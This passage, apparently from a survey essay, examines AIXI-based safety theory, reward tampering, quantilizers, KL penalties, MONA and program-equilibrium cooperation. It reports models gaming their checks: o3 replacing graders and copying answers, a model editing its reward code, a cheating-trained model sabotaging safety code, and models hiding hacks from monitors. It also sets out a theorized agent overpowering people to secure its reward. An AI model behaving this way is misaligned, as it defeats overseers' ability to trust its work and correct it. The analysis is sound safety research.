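5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably do it.
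6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first three assumptions give the agent a reason to test the hypotheses, and the fourth makes it able to. It can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis. From then on, the agent's best plan is to keep a high number in front of the camera for as long as possible, and people who might remove the paper are an obstacle. The last two assumptions imply that the agent could overcome those people.

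The agent would also have no natural stopping point. In Cohen's example, an agent can raise its chance of maximum reward for the next million years from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. The gain is tiny, but the agent would still pursue it because it has no better use for the energy. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as competition for resources that leaves people without the energy to grow food.

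One of the podcast's hosts suggested holding up the piece of paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that a slightly longer proximal hypothesis would still fit the training data, namely that the reward is what the camera sees except when somebody presses the "doesn't count" button. Enough corrections of this kind might make the proximal hypothesis too complicated to be plausible, and Cohen thought the idea was worth investigating.

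The argument depends heavily on Assumption 3, which Cohen accepts can fail. For a program that has only ever seen chess positions, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a planet with a computer that simulates chess, so the program would never test the alternative. The argument for expecting tampering is therefore strongest for agents that already need a detailed model of the real world for their tasks.

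### Whether reward is a goal at all

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes the underlying assumption that a trained agent aims at reward. The most common training methods use reward only to adjust the network, which need not receive the reward, represent it or aim at it, just as a person can pick up a habit without aiming at whatever reinforced it. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably skip the task to get the reward when it can't have both, and argues that training does not generally produce such agents.

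Cohen's main reply concerns agents that must learn what counts as success while they act. Suppose an agent plays each of a long series of unfamiliar video games 50 times. To do well, it has to treat the on-screen score as evidence about its goal, experiment, and then do whatever raises the score. Any such evidence is a physical signal that the agent could interfere with. Cohen also doubts that a system could collect reward far better than any person without trying to. In Cohen's view, saying that a chess program simply wants to win is another way of saying that it has a very strong bias towards the distal hypothesis.

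The reply is sound for agents that see their reward and keep learning from it, but it is much less informative about a deployed network whose weights are fixed and which receives no reward. In 2023 Turner narrowed the claim to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust behaviour directly and do not plan with a model of future reward. AIXI does plan with such a model, so the narrower claim does not contradict the theorems about AIXI. The disagreement is about which real systems resemble AIXI. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

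### Short episodes

Developers usually train language models in episodes: each task gets its own score, and the next one starts afresh.

Assumption 4 fails most clearly for a model whose goal covers only one short task. In the two-button example, the experiment was worthwhile only if more than four steps remained. Similarly, this model has little time to make up the reward it loses while finding out where its score comes from, and it gains nothing by securing the reward channel after the task is over. Cohen agrees that the argument does not apply to agents with sufficiently short horizons. But an agent with a one-hour horizon might still gain by breaking the clock that marks the end of the hour.

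Assumption 2 is also doubtful. AIXI calculates what an experiment is worth, whereas a trained network mostly carries out behaviour that training has reinforced. A model that reasons at length before acting can plan an experiment, but nothing ensures that it will judge correctly whether the experiment is worth running. Assumption 1 holds only in part, because a language model can predict how people will score its work but usually can't check the prediction, since it is never shown the reward.

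By contrast, assumption 3 may fit language models better than it fits most earlier systems. Language models' training text contains many test suites, grading scripts and discussions of cheating, so the hypothesis that a score comes from a file on the computer is a simple one for them. Whether assumptions 5 and 6 hold depends mainly on a system's access and abilities.

Training also does some of the exploring that AIXI would do, because a model tries many actions over many episodes. If altering a test file raises the score, the algorithm reinforces that action, even if the model has no theory of where reward comes from. But the algorithm doesn't reinforce actions for benefits that come only after the episode ends. This suggests that models trained in short episodes will often exploit or alter the grader for their current task, but will rarely try to secure future reward.

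### What experimenters have found

The evidence so far fits that pattern. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates new AI models. Most of the report's examples come from OpenAI's o3. In one task, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip and compared the program's output with a known answer. The program o3 wrote copied the answer from the running scoring system, which had already calculated it, and disabled a function that the timer needed. In another task, o3 replaced the grader with code that always reported success.

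METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, and o3 did it in every run of one of them. METR suggests that this may be because the model could read the whole scoring function in the research tasks. That would fit Cohen's point about assumption 3, since a model that can see how the score works needs no ingenuity to suspect that it might be able to score well without doing the task as intended.

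After o3 had planned the trick with the graphics chip, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention. It answered "no" every time, so it was not simply confused about what people wanted. On a different task, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. When METR presented that task as help for scientists whose research had real-world consequences, o3 still hacked in 14 of 20 attempts.

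Replacing a grader closely matches the delusion box, because a program chosen by the agent stands between the real result and the score. This is reward tampering if the grader supplies the reward in training, whereas returning a stolen answer to an intact grader is ordinary reward hacking. In METR's tests, o3 received no reward for its scores, however it obtained them. METR takes the behaviour as evidence of what training had taught the model. METR did not describe o3 trying to stop people from repairing a grader, and the model usually explained openly what it was doing.

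Anthropic researchers tested whether a model would tamper with a real training reward in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained the model on a series of tasks that invited increasingly serious cheating, beginning with flattery, and then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It edited the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. A model that has learned to game its tasks can therefore go on to tamper with its reward without being trained to do so, although this was rare in the experiment.

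In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of how learning to cheat on coding tasks affects a model's other behaviour. Researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to end the test program early with a signal that meant success. Once the model was cheating regularly, it also misbehaved where no reward was at stake. When asked to work on the code of a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model went on cheating.

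AIXI does not help explain the Anthropic result. Its only aim from the start is to maximize total reward, so a sentence that leaves the rewards unchanged gives it no reason to become more or less hostile in other situations. The Anthropic result seems to depend on what a network associates with cheating after being trained on so much human writing.

Training models not to exploit a task can hide the behaviour. METR cites an OpenAI finding that such models sometimes cheat in cleverer ways that are harder for a monitor to detect. The theory is at least consistent with this, since an agent like AIXI would also hide its plans if disclosing them lowered its reward. But METR's warning rests on experiments and on ordinary reasoning about which behaviour training rewards, and does not depend on AIXI.

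### Who saw it first

Ordinary reward hacking is older than AIXI. Goodhart's law dates from 1975, when the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. Ring and Orseau treat this kind of failure as familiar, giving the example of a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles and ends up circling. Their paper did, however, come out five years before OpenAI's best-known example, a game-playing agent that drove its boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race.

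The idea that a learner might go straight for its reward signal was available before Hutter defined AIXI. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain areas of their own brains. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko rated its own rules by how useful they were, and one rule gained a high rating by adding its name to discoveries that other rules had made. Steve Omohundro's 2008 essay *The Basic AI Drives* also made the link to self-preservation informally, three years before Ring and Orseau's survival agents.

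Research on AIXI was not the first to identify reward hacking, and on tampering it mostly restated an existing worry. But it made the argument precise enough for people to examine each assumption. The rats and Eurisko show that tampering can happen, but give little idea of when to expect it. Under Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's assumptions, the danger depends on how long an agent seeks reward, how much reward it loses by experimenting, and whether it keeps learning from the signal. This gives developers a specific reason to be cautious about having agents seek reward over longer periods. The argument also explains why short episodes are a safeguard, though developers were already using them for practical reasons.

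### AIXI Labs

AIXI Labs, directed by Cole Wyeth, is now trying to find out whether the theory can do more. The other members of its core team are Hutter, the research director, and Aram Ebtekar, the founding research scientist. The group is recruiting people to run experiments on agents built from language models and to look for the risks that its theory predicts, such as deception and power-seeking. It also plans to adapt safety measures from conservative variants of AIXI to such agents, and asks recruits to report where the measures fail as well as where they work.

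In its July 2026 announcement, AIXI Labs says it prefers AIXI to more practical theory because textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. That assumption excludes irreversible disasters, which matter most for safety. The group argues that present AI systems already resemble AIXI more than they resemble textbook methods. It does not want to make them more like AIXI, and expects to argue against training that would do so.

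In a long comment below the announcement, one reader disputes the connection. The commenter accepts that one could define a series of agents that converges on AIXI, but sees little reason to think that ordinary training produces one. The comment argues that, in practice, developers use reward as a signal to get the behaviour they want. AIXI's formal problem leaves out this purpose, so AIXI unsurprisingly ignores it. Developers settled on pretraining followed by short episodes partly because that combination conveys their wishes fairly well, and they will be reluctant to adopt anything that conveys them worse. The commenter would rather study *assistance games*, in which an agent tries to serve a person whose goals it must infer, and challenges AIXI Labs to exhibit a series of agents that get steadily better at these games until one suddenly stops heeding the signal.

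This objection is stronger than Turner's because it applies even to agents that do pursue reward. But it assumes that developers will notice when the signal stops working, and the OpenAI finding that METR cites gives some reason to doubt that they always will.

The group rightly hopes to support its case with evidence that is surprising in advance. More examples of models altering their graders would not qualify, since ordinary accounts of training already predict them. A better experiment would use agents that see their score as they work, and would gradually lengthen the period over which the score counts. If Cohen, Hutter and Osborne are right, capable agents should begin to test where the score comes from once the period is long enough to make the effort worthwhile, even if training never reinforced such behavior. If tampering appears only where training has rewarded similar behavior,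 the commenter's doubts about AIXI as a model of real systems will look well founded.

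## Quantilizers and conservative agents

AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward, however strange. Several theorists have tried to make ideal agents safer by limiting how hard they optimize. One of their proposals, the quantilizer, closely resembles two methods that developers now use on language models, so it is a good candidate for a design that moved from theory into practice.

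### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution *D*, which might give the probability that a person would take each possible action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q* of the distribution, and samples an action from what remains. When *q* is 1, it imitates the person. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer limited to actions that a person might take.

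Suppose the task is to make money on the stock market. A maximizer might crash the market if that made the most money. A quantilizer with a *q* of 0.01 picks from the most profitable 1% of what human traders might do, and very little of that involves crashing the market.

The safety guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. The probabilities of the actions that the quantilizer keeps add up to *q*, so it divides each of them by *q* to make them add up to 1. No action therefore becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under *D*. Let *c*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does, which is never negative and which the utility function may miss completely. Writing *Q*(*a*) for the quantilizer's probability of choosing *a*, its expected harm is

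Σ *Q*(*a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (*D*(*a*)/*q*) × *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × the expected harm under *D*.

With a *q* of 0.01, the quantilizer does at most 100 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. If people would cause a disaster once in a million attempts, the quantilizer would cause one at most once in 10,000. This limit holds even if nobody knows in advance what the disaster is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that Taylor also proved quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep harm this low.

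The guarantee weakens quickly when an agent makes many choices. If it quantilizes ten times with a *q* of 0.01, a harmful sequence of actions can become 100<sup>10</sup> times as likely, so the guarantee no longer protects against it. One remedy is to quantilize once, over complete policies. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) gave an efficient algorithm for this in worlds with finitely many states.

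The guarantee also assumes that whatever the utility function leaves out can only make things worse, or at most slightly better. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that if the omitted part could be hugely good but only moderately bad, either plain imitation or plain maximizing offers a better guarantee than quantilizing. If it could be hugely good or hugely bad, only imitation has any guarantee.

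Carey then tried the method on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. A car rewarded for being far to the right sat on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. A hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over. A pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely. Quantilizers, which learned from only the highest-scoring human attempts, beat the reward maximizer on the true goal in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball.

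### Best-of-*n* and divergence penalties

In *best-of-n sampling*, a developer draws *n* answers from a language model, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. OpenAI used this in 2021 for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, with *n* as high as 64. An answer can be returned only if it is drawn, and the chance of drawing it at least once in *n* tries is at most *n* times the chance of drawing it in one. Expected harm is therefore at most *n* times that of a single draw, so best-of-100 has the same bound as Taylor's for a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.01.

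The second practice is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Developers measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of ln(π(*y*)/π<sub>0</sub>(*y*)) over the answers *y* that the new model gives, where π(*y*) is an answer's probability under the new model and π<sub>0</sub>(*y*) its probability under the reference model. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal result, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, is

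π*(*y*) ∝ π<sub>0</sub>(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/β),

where *R*(*y*) is the reward. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action in the top group by 1/*q* and drops the rest, whereas here the multiplier rises smoothly with the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely. With a β of 0.1, that limit is about 22,000.

This limit holds only if training reaches the ideal result. In general, a small KL divergence is a weaker safeguard than a quantilizer, because it is an average and can stay small even when one rare answer becomes far more likely. A quantilizer with a *q* of 0.01 has a divergence of ln 100, about 4.6. Another policy could raise an answer's probability from one in 100 million to one in five with a divergence of only 3.2. The quantilizer could raise it to at most one in a million.

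### Where the practices came from

Neither practice seems to have come from Taylor's work. Speech recognition systems were already choosing among lists of candidate transcriptions in the 1990s. The divergence penalty came from control theory, where researchers developed "KL control" in the 2000s. Natasha Jaques and colleagues used it in 2017 to improve a network that composed melodies while preserving what it had learned about music. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, list that work among the early examples of the practice, whose best-known product is ChatGPT. They cite quantilization separately, as "closely related".

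*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) derives the same formula in another way, by treating the reference model as a prior and high reward as evidence. Carey reports that Mishra and colleagues arrived at the quantilizer independently in 2017, while looking for a way to stop a planner from exploiting errors in its learned model of the world.

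Citations would miss any influence through conversation. Paul Christiano, who knew MIRI's research well, co-authored the 2019 OpenAI paper that applied the penalty to language models trained on human preferences. But developers had a more immediate reason to use the penalty, because without it their models drift into odd text that happens to score well. On the available evidence, they invented it independently of the quantilizer, which therefore fails two tests, since it was not used and the insight would have arrived without it.

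Taylor's own contribution was the worst-case bound, and developers do not seem to choose *n* or β with it in mind. One reason is that the bound is only as good as the trusted distribution, and a raw language model imitates all kinds of people. Another is the cost of sampling, since with a *q* of 0.01, finding one answer in the top 1% takes about 100 samples on average. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) argued that quantilizing a language model gives little optimization for the money, and that a larger model trained for longer would probably do better.

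Nobody has a practical version of quantilization for agents that carry out long plans. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research group Forethought, one of the people behind a related proposal for risk-averse AI called training a quantilizer an open problem.

### Pessimism, and a flaw in imitation

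Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter took a different approach in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent resembles AIXI but plans for the worst case. It keeps a set of its most probable hypotheses about the world, estimates each plan's reward under each hypothesis, and chooses the plan whose lowest reward is highest.

Suppose nobody has ever drained a certain reservoir. For every hypothesis, there is a slightly longer one that matches it on everything so far but also implies that draining the reservoir ends all reward. Nothing the agent has seen can refute this. If the agent is pessimistic enough, the longer hypothesis is in the set it considers, so it leaves the reservoir alone. It would also explore very little, so Cohen and Hutter let it hand decisions to a human mentor. They proved that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent never causes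 an unprecedented event of the kind its designers worry about. They also proved that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less.

In 2024 Cohen and Hutter, with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, used a similar construction to criticize the KL penalty. In their model, trusted people take the first actions, and a Bayesian predictor with the Solomonoff prior learns to imitate them. An agent then maximizes reward, subject to a limit on its total divergence from the imitator. The designers hope this limit keeps the agent close to what the people would do.

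By the theorem, once a simple event occurs for the first time, the agent has a policy available that earns nearly the maximum reward and whose total divergence from the imitator, over the rest of the agent's life, stays below a fixed number. That number depends mainly on how long a program it takes to specify the reward and the event, and does not depend on how careful the people were.

For any program that describes how the people behave, another program behaves identically until the event happens and then switches to maximizing reward. If the switch takes 50 extra bits, the second program has at least 2<sup>−50</sup> times the weight of the first. Data from before the event can't change this ratio, since both programs have made the same predictions. The imitator therefore assigns the switch a small but nonzero probability. An agent that makes the switch incurs about 50 bits of divergence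 once, and can then maximize reward without adding more.

More training data helps only by covering more of the simple events. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Quantilizers have a similar weakness when their trusted distribution is a learned imitation of human behavior. The imitator might assign a probability of one in a million to an action that people would never take. A quantilizer with a *q* of 0.01 could then take that action once in 10,000 times without breaking the bound.

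The researchers also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and an agent built on another copy played the teacher. The teacher's reward depended on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. Its divergence was limited to either 10 or 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms) per conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored each empty reply as a neutral 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fit more replies into the conversation. Nearly all the divergence occurred at the start, as in the proof.

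At a divergence of 10 nats, the teacher kept answering the student with silence only some of the time. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who does this. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 picked the original model over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

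The experiment confirms that reinforcement learning can find a simple, unhuman behaviour that an imitator has failed to rule out. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it does not test whether policies that earn close to the maximum reward are simple in general. Experimenters already knew that the penalty was imperfect. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had measured how true performance first rises and then falls as a model moves away from its starting point. The theorem adds a reason to expect that better imitation will not fix the problem, and that reason would have been hard to find through experiments on small models. It also suggests that developers should count the divergence over a whole conversation instead of per word.

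Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses assigns. If three hypotheses put an action at 30%, 20% and 0%, the imitator puts it at 0%. It uses the leftover probability to ask for help. As long as the true description of the people it imitates is among the hypotheses, the imitator never makes an action more likely than they would, so an agent that stays close to the imitator stays at least as close to the people. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator with a real network. AIXI Labs, which takes much of its inspiration from Cohen's conservative agents, says practical versions will need somewhat new machine learning science.

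### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which limits how far ahead a model is trained to optimize. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with later rewards as well as immediate ones. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it looks for the rest of the task. The model can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

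The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both the same feedback. In the first, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on good hidden tests.

In another setting, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more sceptically than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. The MONA model scored about as well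 as possible without knowing the nationality.

The third setting is a small version of Cohen's example of a piece of paper in front of the camera. An agent on a grid is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent can score twice if it blocks the camera first. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed the released results for neural networks. Ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time and to the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

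MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers. It also gives up good strategies that no overseer would have recognized, like move 37, which puzzled experts when DeepMind's AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise against using MONA on current systems, and no major laboratory appears to have announced using it to train products.

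MONA has a clearer link to formal theory than best-of-*n* or the KL penalty. Tom Everitt, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Hutter, later developed a theory of incentives with co-authors at DeepMind and elsewhere. They draw a decision as a diagram of arrows and ask what an optimal agent would gain by controlling. The agent has an incentive to control something exactly when a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues, who thank Everitt for discussions about the method, used this criterion to prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has none beyond the current step.

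Given the diagrams, the proof takes a few lines, but it covers only incentives, so a trained model could still stumble on a long-range trick by accident. The diagram also makes it easy to see that approval should not be based on real outcomes, because that would restore the path from the action through later events to the reward. When the researchers based approval for loan summaries on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hidden signals about nationality came back.

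MONA's core idea appears in older, less formal work. Farquhar and colleagues credit Christiano's 2014 essay on approval-directed agents with a similar aim, and cite work from 2012 in which Knox and Stone trained short-sighted agents on human feedback. Ordinary chatbot training, in which people rate one response at a time, already comes close to MONA. MONA has been used, at least in experiments, and is the best example here of a design that moved from theory to practice. But most of it would probably have existed without the theory of incentives, which itself owes little to the assumption of unlimited computing power.

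MONA's performance with realistic approval is also uncertain. The overseer in the grid experiment was perfect, so Heath replaced it with small classifiers that had to learn which actions deserved approval. The best agent never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so longer training might have produced either competence or more cheating.

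## Agents that cooperate by proving things about each other

AIXI and the safer agents modelled on it act alone. Another group of idealized models involves pairs of programs that can read each other's source code before they act. According to the main theorem about these models, two programs can cooperate where standard game theory predicts that both will defect, because each can prove that the other will cooperate.

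### The prisoner's dilemma with readable code

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does (3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). Two self-interested players who meet only once should therefore both defect, and each gets 1 when both could have had 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own.

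Now suppose each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit J. V. Howard with introducing this idea in 1988. In the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, traces it to about 1984 and says people reinvented it about three times. Moshe Tennenholtz, one of those who reinvented it, named it *program equilibrium* in 2004.

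The early papers all found the same solution, a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

This equilibrium is fragile. Two such programs defect against each other if their code differs by an extra space, a comment, or a harmless rewording such as "if the codes differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". The players would have to agree on the exact text in advance, which is hard if they write their programs independently and perhaps years apart.

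A better program would respond to what the other program does. It could run the other program and copy its choice, but two programs that do this would simulate each other forever.

### Löb's theorem

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that decide whether to cooperate by searching for proofs about their opponent instead of simulating it. The paper grew out of a 2013 workshop at MIRI and credits Vladimir Slepnev with its main result. One program, FairBot, cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. In the idealized version, FairBot can search proofs of every length. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also describe programs by encoding them as numbers.

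As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This is surprising because each program's proof search seems to depend on the other's succeeding first, which suggests that both searches will fail and both programs will defect.

Let ⊢ *P* mean that the system proves *P*, and let □*P* be the statement, written inside the system, that a proof of *P* exists. Löb's theorem is then:

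if ⊢ (□*P* → *P*), then ⊢ *P*.

By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true, then it can prove *P* itself. Even a reliable system can therefore prove □*P* → *P*, which means that its proofs of *P* can be relied on, only for statements it already proves. When *P* is "0 = 1", this gives Kurt Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

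The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If Ψ has a proof, then *P*." Suppose Ψ does have a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that Ψ has one. These two proofs give a proof of *P*, and by assumption, *P* is true if it has a proof. So if Ψ has a proof, then *P* is true. This is what Ψ states, and the system can carry out every step of the argument, so it proves Ψ, and *P* follows.

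Now take two FairBots, which need not have the same code. Let *A* be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and *B* be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". Peano arithmetic proves each of these lines:

1. □*A* → *B*, and □*B* → *A*. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*). Anything that proves both statements proves each of them.
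4. □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. *A* and *B*. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

Since *A* and *B* both have proofs, each FairBot finds the proof it was looking for. The argument depends only on what the programs do when a proof exists, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate, as do some that use different axioms.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this check, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

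The extra check needs a stronger set of axioms. To show that FairBot defects against a constant defector, PrudentBot must show that Peano arithmetic contains no proof that the defector cooperates. Such a proof could exist only if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. For this check, PrudentBot therefore adds an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

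Barasz and colleagues defended the exploitation with the example of a cold virus, which could mutate to make its host much sicker but doesn't, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting friends. They were also cautious about applying their theorems. They asked whether intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas and answered "In a word, no, not yet", because their set-up assumed a perfectly reliable exchange of code and perhaps intractably long computations.

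### Proofs of limited length

No real program can search infinitely many proofs, so Critch considered a FairBot that searches only proofs of up to *k* characters in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). The paper's bounded version of Löb's theorem applies to a statement *p*(*k*) about a number *k*. Suppose a proof system proves that, for every *k*, *p*(*k*) is true if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters. Then, if *f* grows fast enough, the system proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

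In an efficient proof system, *f* only has to grow faster than the logarithm of *k*, which is roughly the number of characters needed to write *k*. A pair of FairBots easily meets this condition because *f*(*k*) = *k*. Critch also showed that the two programs can have different limits on proof length. The result covers any two programs that cooperate when they find a proof that the other cooperates, with some extra proof length allowed for long opponents.

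The theorem guarantees that a short enough proof exists, but not that a program could find it in a reasonable time. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analysed programs that try every string of characters in alphabetical order. The search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Even with only two symbols, there are about 10<sup>90</sup> strings of 300 characters, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

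A program could finish in a fraction of a second if it checked the right proof first. Critch and colleagues conjecture that with a better proof search, two such programs could cooperate on an ordinary computer. But the right proof depends on how both designers wrote their programs, so supplying it in advance would require some of the coordination that FairBot was meant to make unnecessary.

Critch and colleagues call the limited FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They also describe CUPOD, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. Two CUPODs with a large enough limit defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem that proof exists. The researchers asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what two DUPOCs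 would do. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% wrongly guessed that the search would run out and the programs would defect.

This is good evidence that informal argument would not have produced the result as soon. The case is weaker for most of the work on AIXI and quantilizers. Even the theorists made a mistake in applying the theorem. One exercise in the 2022 paper, marked "easy", concerns a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. The printed answer, that this program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, was wrong.

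*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) refuted this answer. Since the opponent never defects, the statement the program tries to prove amounts to "I will defect". A proof of that statement would make the program defect, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists, and the program defects against a harmless opponent.

Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, which the 2022 paper had left open. They built a proof system in which "cooperate" and "defect" are interchangeable labels, so swapping them throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Since each program is the other with the labels swapped, they must choose opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates.

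Duclaux and colleagues checked all their results in the proof language Lean. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code, in about two months. Proving theorems about small programs is therefore much less laborious now. But the researchers still didn't run their programs and instead proved what they would do, because searching every proof up to the limit remains impractical. They also left a few pairings undecided. In these, one program has to prove that another's search fails, and nobody knows how long such a proof must be.

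### Simulation instead of proof

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) solved the problem of endless simulation without requiring programs to prove anything about each other. Its program cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action.

When two copies meet, each may simulate the other, which may simulate the first, and so on. The chain has a chance ε of stopping at each level, so if ε is 5%, it contains 20 programs on average. The last program cooperates and each of the others copies the one it ran, so both players are certain to cooperate. However, the program also cooperates with a constant defector 5% of the time, and then gets 0 instead of 1. With the payoffs above, no opponent can do better than always cooperating as long as ε is below one half.

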